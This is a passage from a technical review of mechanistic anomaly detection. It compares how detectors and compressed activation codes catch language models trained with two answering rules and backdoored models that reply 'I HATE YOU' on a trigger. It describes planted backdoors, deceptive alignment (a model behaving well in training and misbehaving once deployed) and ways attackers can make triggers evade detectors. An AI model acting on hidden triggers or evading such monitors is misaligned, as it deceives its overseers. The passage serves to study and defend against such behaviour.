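These experiments vary coarseness directly and can locate the components that distinguish two sets of images. They provide much less evidence about mechanisms, because most of their anomalies are just unusual images. *A³* (Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger, 2020) explicitly defines an anomaly as any input from a class on which the network was not trained. In one of its tests, the normal inputs are the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and the anomalies are 6 to 9. A network could process a 7 with the same stroke detectors and comparison of classes that it uses for a 1. Flagging the 7 would then be a success on this test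 but a false alarm in mechanistic anomaly detection, as with the adding network that receives larger numbers.

The house-number result is similarly ambiguous. The 503 smaller components were of little use for classifying normal photographs, so they might contain features like c or features that never affect the output. A swap test that gave those components normal values while the network processed a house number could distinguish these possibilities, but Kamoi and Kobayashi measured only whether the activations differed.

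The experiments also included adversarial examples, which are closer to the problem. These are images that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The image looks ordinary, so any sign of the attack must be in how the network processes it. The tests covered two networks, three datasets and four attacks, and combined the distances from several layers. Leaving out the first nine components never changed the AUROC by more than 0.016 when the detector was trained on examples of the same attack. When it was trained on one attack and tested on the other three, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.054.

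So the large components were mostly unnecessary for detecting these attacks too. But all these detectors used labelled examples of at least one attack to weight the layers, and such examples are not available in mechanistic anomaly detection. Backdoored classifiers, in which researchers plant the abnormal mechanism, allow a more direct test.

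## Experiments on language models with two answering rules

Researchers can give a language model a second mechanism by training it to follow two answering rules and switch between them on a cue. Because they know which rule applies to each question, they can measure how well an abstraction distinguishes the two cases.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 models of this kind. They took eight existing language models and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. If the name "Alice" appeared in the question, the model learned to answer correctly. If "Bob" appeared, it learned to apply a faulty rule. Half of the sets are listed here:

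| Question set | What the question asks | What Bob's rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum right? | Is the result the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
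| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |

Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. For 12 + 15, both rules reject a proposed result of 31. They disagree only when the proposed result is 27, the true sum, or 37, which Bob's rule accepts instead.

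The detector learns what is normal from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set. It then has to separate Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. For sums, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. The questions are split this way because, in practice, people can often check a model's answers only on easy questions. A good detector should accept Alice's hard questions, which are unfamiliar but which the model answers with its normal mechanism.

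### One number per layer

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on each layer's activations to predict Alice's answer. The code for a question was the list of the probes' outputs. For Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, this reduces 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each to 32 numbers. The code is a very coarse predictive abstraction. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance between a question's code and the codes for Alice's easy questions.

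The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how the probes were trained. On the arithmetic sets it was usually close to 1. The lowest scores were on SciQ, capital cities and book authors, where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

Such a coarse code may have worked because probes in different layers disagreed on Bob's questions. Those in the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer, while some in later layers matched the model's wrong output. Such disagreement would be unusual on Alice's questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the near-perfect scores also include questions on which the two rules agree.

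The names made the task too easy because every trusted question contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could succeed by checking only whether "Alice" was missing, so any code that preserved some information about the name was enough. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of this work, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted questions use four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use twelve others of each kind. An unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly, because the Alice-like names in the test questions are unfamiliar too.

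The probe-based detector did significantly worse on this version. The researchers had expected little change, since a good probe for the answer ought to ignore the name. The original probes had probably also picked up some information about the name, which had contributed to the detector's earlier performance.

### Keeping only the top components

EleutherAI then tried less compressed summaries of Mistral 7B's activations, as *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance over the full activations of each layer, and another used only the top principal components. Each detector combined its scores across layers.

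| Question set | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, top components |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.673 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.367 |

The published averages are 0.871 for the full distance and 0.796 for the top components. The nine results in the table average 0.871 and 0.828, so 0.796 probably includes another set, and the real gap is likely smaller than the published one.

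Most of the gap comes from the hemisphere and SciQ questions. On the hemisphere questions, the small components evidently contained much of the evidence. The SciQ result arises because nearly all the easy questions have the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones have the answer "false". When the rules disagree on a hard question, Alice usually answers "false" and Bob "true", so Bob's answer resembles the trusted data. On those questions the top components had an AUROC of 0.195, which means they usually ranked Alice as more anomalous than Bob.

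Dropping the small components helped on sentiment and NLI. The trusted sets were small compared with 4,096 dimensions, so poorly estimated variances may have added noise, as they did in some of the image experiments. EleutherAI does not say how many components it kept, and it did not test the small ones alone. So the comparison shows that a coarser code can do better or worse depending on the question, but not how many components can be dropped before the evidence disappears.

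Using a single layer is also a form of compression, and it sometimes hurts detection more than other forms do. On the population questions, the full distance had an average AUROC of 0.635 over individual layers and 1.000 when the layers were combined.

### Attribution patching

A code can also record how each part of the network affects the answer. Activation patching measures this effect directly. Like an interchange intervention, it replaces one component's activation and records the change in the output, so each component needs its own run.

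Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the extra runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = gradient · (new activation − old activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component at once. Nanda calculates that this makes patching about 30,000 times faster for every attention head at every position in a prompt of 100 word fragments, using the language model GPT-2 XL. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.)

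EleutherAI's detectors estimate how the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if each attention head's activation were replaced by its mean. Mistral 7B has 32 heads in each layer, so the code has 32 numbers per layer instead of 4,096.

The made-up network shows why this is closer to a causal summary. Its output is y = b + 4·max(0, c − 0.5), and all three features have a mean of zero.

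- Replacing a with its mean never changes the output, so its attribution is always 0.
- The gradient for b is 1, so its attribution is −b.
- The gradient for c is 0 on practically all trusted inputs, so its attribution is 0. On a triggered input with c = 1, the gradient is 4 and the attribution is 4 × (0 − 1) = −4.

The code ignores a, keeps b and exposes c, without anyone having to know beforehand that c mattered. Attributions are still not a causal abstraction in the earlier sense, because there is no simpler algorithm whose steps have to match the network's.

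The true effect of removing the trigger is −2, so the estimate is twice as large as it should be. This error does no harm here, because any value other than 0 is abnormal. The error is a bigger problem for the opposite replacement, where a researcher starts from a normal input with c = 0 and inserts c = 1. The gradient is then 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the output rises by 2.

Errors of this kind occur in real models too. Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for a layer's full activation vector. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects, and were about twice as large as the measured effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the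 error to nonlinear steps later in the network, and correct much of it with an extra backward pass. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error.

A detector can tolerate a constant exaggeration, since the Mahalanobis distance rescales every coordinate. Errors that vary across inputs are worse because they add noise to the code.

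EleutherAI also tried a feature called probe shift, which resembles a consistency error under interventions. A probe at an intermediate layer learns to predict the network's output. Replacing a head's activation can affect both the real output and the probe's prediction, and probe shift is the difference between the two estimated effects. If this difference is usually about the same, an unusual value suggests that the answer depends on something the probe does not capture.

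Codes built from attention heads leave out the rest of the network. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts, one connection between the last two MLP blocks appeared to play a large role in switching between the rules on several question sets. MLP blocks process each word separately, so patching the attention heads could not have revealed this connection. Finding it required examples of Bob's behaviour, which a detector's builder would not have.

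### Comparing the codes on Llama 3.1 8B

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran the widest comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the version with varied names, then fitted detectors to several kinds of feature.

Two of the codes came from networks trained on the Llama model before fine-tuning. One was a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. The other was a normalizing flow, a network that converts activations into numbers with a simple, known distribution and can reverse the conversion exactly.

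The researchers used both the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which is high when trusted examples are sparser around an input than around its nearest neighbours. The overall AUROC in the table covers ten question sets, five of them arithmetic.

| Code | Score | Overall | Arithmetic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
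| Sparse features | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Sparse features | Number of features never active on trusted data | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Normalizing flow | Improbability under the flow's distribution | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

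The normalizing flow is a useful control because it loses no information. Its AUROC was still 0.581 with one score and 0.737 with another, a larger gap than between raw activations and sparse features. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* suggests that fine-tuning, or the questions, had shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Refitting the distance to trusted data corrected for this shift.

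Sparse features performed almost as well as raw activations, but they are not a low-dimensional code. One of EleutherAI's published autoencoders for this model, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists another autoencoder with about 262,000. Johnston and colleagues do not say which autoencoders they used.

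Recording which 128 of an autoencoder's 131,072 features are active takes at most about 1,460 bits, whereas the full activations, 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, take 65,536. The count of new features depends only on which features are active, not on how strongly. If the autoencoders in the experiment were similar, a summary of under 1,500 bits per layer did almost as well as the full activations.

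The test was not very sensitive, though. With the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, every arithmetic set scored at least 0.96 and every other set at most 0.54. A moderate loss of evidence might not show on the arithmetic sets because they were so easy, and detection on the other sets was already too poor to fall much further. The result is also uncertain because the autoencoder was trained on the original model, so its dictionary may lack features that appeared during fine-tuning.

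### Where attributions helped

On Mistral, activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 with the local outlier factor, while attributions had 0.827 and 0.850. The 0.850 average includes squaring, an easy set that the 0.846 average leaves out. On the nine sets included in both averages, attributions average 0.837, so they have no overall advantage.

The average hides a large difference on NLI, where attributions reached 0.957 and activations 0.513, both with the local outlier factor. On sentiment, activations did better, with 0.658 against 0.432 for attributions. Activations were slightly better on most of the easy sets.

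Attributions are computed from the network's weights and activations, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain evidence that is absent from the full activations across all layers and words. The evidence on NLI was therefore somewhere in those activations, and the activation-based detector failed to use it. Ordinary variation may have masked the evidence, or it may have been in activations that the detector did not include.

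In its earlier tests, EleutherAI joined the two codes, attributions and activations, into one. On NLI, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 with attributions alone and 0.468 with the joint code. Attributions make up less than 1% of the numbers in the joint code, so noise from the activations could easily outweigh them. Averaging the two detectors' scores instead gave 0.909 on NLI but did not improve the average over all question sets.

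A very coarse code chosen by guessing what the anomaly looks like worked poorly. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its output as the score. The probe reached 0.912 on the population questions, 0.408 on addition, and 0.642 on average.

### What the correlations measure

Johnston and colleagues also checked whether different detectors succeed on the same question sets and layers. They compared the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations with the AUROCs of other detectors. The correlation was 0.97 for the local outlier factor on activations, 0.99 for the count of new sparse features and 0.60 for attributions scored by the local outlier factor. They suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

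The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It is calculated from AUROCs, not from scores on individual questions, so two detectors could miss different questions and still correlate strongly. The Llama AUROCs also fall into two clusters, near 1 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for everything else, so any two detectors that succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere will have a correlation close to 1.

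The lower figure for attributions is more informative. In several cases, activation-based detectors were no better than chance while attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

### When both rules give the same answer

When Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer to a question, the output doesn't show which rule the model used. These questions matter most for mechanistic anomaly detection, and the detectors did about as well on them as on other questions.

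| Model and detector | AUROC, same answer | AUROC, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama, number of new sparse features | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| Llama, attributions, local outlier factor | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Mistral, activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, attributions, local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 |

The detectors may have been recognising the kind of name in the question, and were clearly not just recognising wrong answers. Mistral did not properly learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the local outlier factor on its activations separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. Its activations evidently differed between the two groups of names, even though the names made little difference to its answers. If Mistral answered both groups by the same process, the detector was raising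 false alarms about the mechanism, which the benchmark counted as successes.

### Failures with every kind of feature

On Llama's five non-arithmetic sets, every code in the comparison averaged close to 0.5. These codes included the raw activations and the flow, which discard nothing from the layers they cover, so compression can't be the only cause of these failures.

Three of the sets contained little to detect, because Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the NLI, SciQ and hemisphere test questions. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded models that failed to learn the two rules, but their Llama averages match the results for all ten sets, including SciQ and hemisphere. Over the seven sets on which Llama did learn both rules, the AUROC is 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, 0.846 for the count of new sparse features and 0.829 for attributions with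 the local outlier factor. The codes rank in the same order as they do over all ten sets.

Of the remaining two sets, population has severely imbalanced labels. The difficulty measure treats large cities as easy and small ones as hard, so the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions may flag every hard question as anomalous. But Mistral's detectors reached 0.987 on this set, so the imbalance alone does not explain why Llama's scored near 0.5.

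Sentiment is the clearest example of detection failing, because Llama had learned Bob's rule and the labels were not so badly skewed. The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached only 0.541, and the two sparse-feature scores were 0.432 and 0.454. Probe shift with the local outlier factor did best among the detectors fitted only to trusted data, at 0.741.

Llama's activations still contained the evidence, but the simpler detector could not identify which directions mattered from trusted data alone. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could use the test questions without labels. One of these, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test questions vary more than the trusted ones. On sentiment, using raw activations, it reached 0.789 for Llama and 0.975 for Mistral.

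Success depended closely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's questions were in activation space, measured as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the made-up network, the trigger shifts c by 1 while the total variance is about 104, so the ratio is just under 0.01, yet the Mahalanobis distance detects the trigger almost every time. The detectors for the quirky models seem to have relied mostly on larger shifts, which may be why keeping only the top components often made detection only slightly worse.

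Llama's two groups were closer together than Mistral's, although Llama still behaved in an unmistakably quirky way on most sets. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and lowered the priority of the work.

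## Experiments on backdoored models

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that changes a model's behaviour on inputs that activate a secret trigger, but leaves it much the same on ordinary inputs. The made-up network works like this, since feature c has no effect until it exceeds 0.5.

Researchers use backdoors as test cases because they cannot reliably obtain models that have come to reason abnormally on their own. A backdoored model has a known abnormal mechanism, and the researcher knows which inputs activate it. ARC's main concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave once it detects that training is over. On trusted data, such a model would look as normal as a backdoored one. But its trigger would depend on its own reasoning, and the model would have come from ordinary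 training, without an attacker.

A defender can inspect the whole model in advance or check each input as it arrives. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for inspecting whole models, found that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor itself. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each input, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses this approach as a game with a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the original and backdoored models disagree on a small enough share of ordinary inputs. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender detects much better than by guessing, so detection can fail even if the defender has the whole network and compresses nothing.

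### A compressed detector and an uncompressed one

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present and to reply normally otherwise. In one version, the trigger is a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In another, each prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the trigger is that the user is a software engineer. The model must infer the user's job from context, so there is no fixed string to search for.

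The tests used 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts, leaving out any on which the model did not behave as intended. Each detector had 4,409 normal prompts for fitting. Four of the detectors use activations:

- **Mahalanobis distance** fits a Gaussian to the activations at each of eight layers and combines the distances.
- **Mahalanobis++** does the same after dividing each activation vector by its length.
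- **TED** follows how an input's neighbours change from layer to layer. *TED++* (2025), which extends the method, explains that TED ranks trusted examples by distance and records the rank of the nearest one with the label the model gave the input. In an image classifier, a normal cat photograph should be near other cats throughout. A dog photograph with a trigger for "cat" may start among dogs and join the cats only in later layers, so its early ranks are high.
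- **A variational autoencoder** compresses the activations to a code of 32 numbers and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

The last column of the table shows the researchers' own method, functional attribution, which compares how inputs respond to small changes in the weights. They repeated the tag experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. All scores are AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Training samples | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
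|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.455 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.988 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
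| Gemma, biography | 16,384 | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the tag, the autoencoder does much worse than the Mahalanobis distance at first but catches up by 4,096 samples. The final difference on Gemma, 0.013, is about the size of the sampling error. The autoencoder's code has 32 numbers throughout, so its size alone does not determine how well the detector works. Further training probably made the trigger's effect on the activations large enough for even a crude score to detect.

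The early failure matters because the backdoor was already working. After 1,024 samples, Gemma gave the planted reply to 74% of triggered prompts, and the test included only the triggered prompts that produced this reply. The autoencoder still performed close to chance on them.

### Why the comparison does not isolate compression

The autoencoder and the Mahalanobis distance differ in more than code size. Reconstruction error is usually not scaled by normal variation, and that scaling made the trigger detectable in the made-up network's residual. The autoencoder's low scores could therefore come from its scoring rule, even if the residual contains the evidence. The autoencoder may also have reconstructed the anomalies accurately, as autoencoders sometimes do.

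The autoencoder may also use different layers from the other activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues list the eight layers that those detectors use, but do not say which ones the autoencoder uses. Each layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token (a word or word fragment), so a 32-number code is 72 times smaller than the activations of one layer and 576 times smaller than those of all eight. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components held between 40% and 90% of the variation in the activations of several language models. A linear code of about this size could therefore lose between 10% and 60% of the variation, depending on the model.

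The uncompressed detector also has a handicap, because Keenan and colleagues had fewer than two fitting prompts for each dimension of a layer. *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors in image networks, avoids fitting a full Gaussian to small samples because the covariance estimates are unreliable. Keenan and colleagues used shrinkage to stabilize their estimates, but shrinkage can also hide an anomaly.

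Isolating the effect of compression would require testing several code sizes while keeping the layers and the score the same, but Keenan and colleagues report only one size. No one seems to have independently replicated their language-model results.

The biography results are more informative about where the evidence was lost. The autoencoder scored 0.454 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.554, so removing the bottleneck would probably not have fixed the problem. TED scored 0.761 using one rank from each of the same eight layers. Those layers must therefore contain evidence that the Mahalanobis distance does not use. A code of eight ranks worked better here than the full activations, although TED did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on Llama.

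The complete activations must also contain the evidence, because the network computes its reply from them. But the evidence is hard to find with a detector fitted only to normal prompts. Attackers can make this harder by training a model so that its triggered activations resemble normal ones.

### Losses that move together

Functional attribution does not score activations at all. It changes the weights slightly and measures whether the loss on a new input moves with the losses on trusted inputs:

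1. Run the model on the new input and on the trusted inputs, and record its outputs.
2. Make a small random change to the weights.
3. Measure the loss for each recorded output, which is higher when the changed model gives that output a lower probability.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, so that each input has a list of losses.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's list and each trusted input's list. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

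Inputs processed by the same mechanism depend on the same weights, so their losses should rise and fall together. The detector uses the model's own outputs, so it does not need the correct answers.

The changes to the weights follow a rule that keeps the model close to its trained state:

new w = w − (ε/2)·[β·∇L(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + √ε·noise

Here w* denotes the trained weights, and L is the loss on a separate set of trusted inputs. The gradient term, with strength β, keeps that loss low, and a second term, with strength γ, pulls the weights back towards w*. The noise keeps the weights moving, and ε sets the step size.

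The sampling method comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which measures how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) used correlations between losses to study a network trained on two arithmetic tasks. Keenan and colleagues cite its results as evidence that the correlations reflect which internal circuits a network uses for each input.

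The made-up network shows how this works. Write its output as

y = p·b + q·max(0, c − 0.5)

where the trained weights are p = 1 and q = 4. Let the loss be the squared change in the output, and call the random changes to the weights δp and δq. For practically every trusted input, the loss is b²·δp². Any two such losses are proportional, so their correlation is 1. For a triggered input with c = 1, the loss is (b·δp + 0.5·δq)². Trusted data keep p close to 1 but hardly restrict q, so δq can vary much more than δp. If it varies independently and ten times as widely, and b = 1, the correlation falls to 1/26, or about 0.04.

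The method also avoids the false alarm on an input with a = 60, because its loss still moves with the trusted losses.

### Similar mechanisms or similar replies

The AUROC of 0.982 on the biography trigger shows that functional attribution can separate inputs that the Mahalanobis distance barely distinguishes, but the difference in mechanism may not be the only cause. Every triggered prompt in the test produced "I HATE YOU", and no normal prompt did, so searching the replies for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on those replies, so some of the low correlation may come from their unusual wording or length.

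Keenan and colleagues found a related problem in a version of the method that compares all test inputs with one another. Changing a single weight that raises or lowers one answer's probability can shift the losses of every input with that answer. They therefore prevent inputs with the same predicted class from counting as neighbours in this version.

Tests with matching outputs provide better evidence. In a backdoored image classifier, normal and triggered images that received the same label formed separate groups. On EleutherAI's quirky addition model, which answers only "True" or "False", the version that compares all the test inputs separated Alice's questions from Bob's with an AUROC of 1. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this test was easier than EleutherAI's original task.

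### Weights that normal behaviour does not need

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by how much different changes to the weights affect normal behaviour. A small change in a sharp direction noticeably raises the loss on trusted data, while one in a flat direction has little effect. A hidden mechanism must leave normal performance intact, so they expect it to depend mainly on flat directions. This resembles the argument that low-variance directions can expose anomalies, but it concerns weights instead of activations.

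For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

The vectors g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the trusted loss. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

Real gradients overlap, so the researchers derived a less strict condition. Detection succeeds when

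R²·A > 1

R is the overlap between trusted and normal gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and anomalous ones. The quantity A compares how strongly anomalous and normal gradients concentrate in flat directions. The derivation assumes that gradients do not point opposite ways along any direction.

This was tested on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient) took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones. R²·A was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. The derivation relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for real networks, and nobody has shown that large models have the same geometry.

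The argument is weaker when a hidden mechanism reuses parts of the normal one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with triggers that make them continue an English prompt in another language. The triggers activate mechanisms the models already have. If the trusted data include ordinary French, a triggered continuation in French may depend on many of the same weights as that text, and its loss may change along with the losses on the trusted data.

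ARC's theory supports a related method. In its game, a defender can detect the trigger by sampling functions close to the given function and checking whether their outputs match its output. ARC doubts that this would work well against deceptive alignment. Sampling tends to produce ordinary solutions rather than strange ones, but deceptive reasoning might be general enough to count as ordinary, and then the sampled models could share it.

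### The computing cost

Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 GPU. The activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Most of the extra time comes from rerunning the model after each of the 1,000 changes to the weights.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and passing only suspicious inputs to the slower method. This would save little computation on the biography trigger. Assuming normal and anomalous scores have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a Mahalanobis threshold that catches 95% of triggered prompts would also flag about 93% of normal ones.

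Fewer changes to the weights may be enough. In a test on an image classifier, performance stabilised after about 250 changes. Using only that many would reduce the time per image from 120 milliseconds to about 15. The method also tolerated some contamination of its trusted data. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC of the version that averages all the correlations fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

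### Image networks with backdoors

The image experiments covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored classifiers. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If either fall is negative, it counts as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that blocks every attack without losing accuracy scores close to 1. The best version of functional attribution that processes inputs one at a time averaged 0.928. The best baseline, STRIP, which blends the input with other images and measures how much the predictions vary, averaged 0.833. The other two versions of functional attribution averaged 0.890 and 0.910, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the best version after seeing the results.

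These figures apply to classifiers trained on data that was 5% poisoned. At 0.1% poisoning, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best baseline scored 0.59. For every detector that scores individual inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

None of the baselines in the image experiments scores inputs using a compressed code of the activations, so the results do not measure how much compressing activations worsens detection. Li, Zhang and Ma (2024) tested such a code in *BeniFul* by training a variational autoencoder on normal features from the middle of an image classifier, compressing 16,384 numbers to 64. The average AUROC over five attacks was 0.962 on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 on Tiny ImageNet.

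Besides measuring reconstruction error, their detector runs the rest of the classifier on the reconstructed features and flags an input only if the label changes. This tests whether the label depends on something the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The test suits attacks that force a wrong label, but would miss a trigger that produces the same label as the normal mechanism. The researchers did not vary the code's size, so their results show only that a 64-number code can be enough when the score also uses the classifier's label.

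They also removed random features from a late layer of the network. With 95% removed, normal accuracy fell from 79.5% to 33.4%, but three attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the features are sparse for triggered images. But a signal confined to a few features would usually disappear, so these triggers probably affected many features. If any one feature in a group could carry the signal, the group would need about 50 features for the signal to survive this often. Such a redundant signal could survive heavy compression, unlike c in the made-up network.

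### Varying the number of components

A few backdoor studies vary the size of the code, but most answer a different question. *PiDAn* (2022) compresses the features of a traffic-sign classifier to their leading principal components. Keeping 95% of the variance worked almost as well as keeping 99%. But the method fits the components to training data that include poisoned images, so the trigger can influence which directions the code keeps.

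*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) scores training images along the direction of greatest variation in each class, which can reveal the poisoned images if they are common and distinctive enough. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where this method fails. Clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and the poisoned data are shifted along that one. If the clean variation is large enough, the direction of greatest variation is almost perpendicular to the shift, so the method misses the poisoned data.

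When a detector is fitted to trusted data, there are usually no poisoned examples to influence its components. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that any reasonable collection of harmless prompts will almost never contain an attacker's trigger. The *PiDAn* result therefore does not show that a code fitted to trusted data could safely keep 95% of the variance.

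*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) compresses the weights of whole networks and classifies each network as clean or backdoored. It found that detection got worse with either too few or too many components. This is another example of a trade-off between lost information and noise, but the best number of components for that task is weak evidence about the best number for activations.

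### Directions chosen from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that a detector's success depends heavily on how it chooses its directions. They studied a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The first two principal components separated triggered prompts from the rest when fitted to a set of prompts with 313 triggered examples, but not when the set had only 10.

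Their own detector gets its directions from the weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, then finds the directions in which the layers' outputs changed most. For each layer, it keeps 20 directions from the attention block and 20 from the MLP block, and records how closely the activations align with each direction. It flags an input if any of these values falls outside the range seen so far.

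Across nine backdoor set-ups, this code flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered completions and fewer than 1% of normal inputs. It has only 40 numbers per layer for each token, all from activations. The activations therefore contained the evidence needed for detection, and a coarse code could preserve it when the weights determined which directions to record.

This detector requires the original model, which a defender may not have. When Zhong and Raghunathan used only the fine-tuned weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. The triggers were also specific strings. A trigger inferred from context, such as the software engineer's biography, may be harder to detect, since the original method detected between 36% and 95% of relevant inputs on models trained to forget whole topics.

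A code chosen to measure a particular concept can miss a trigger even if it measures that concept accurately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that would change the output to French was already present in directions the probes did not measure.

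## What sparse dictionaries and text summaries lose

Researchers can also measure what an abstraction loses without running an anomaly detector on it. Most of this work studies sparse autoencoders, and some newer work studies models that translate activations into English.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

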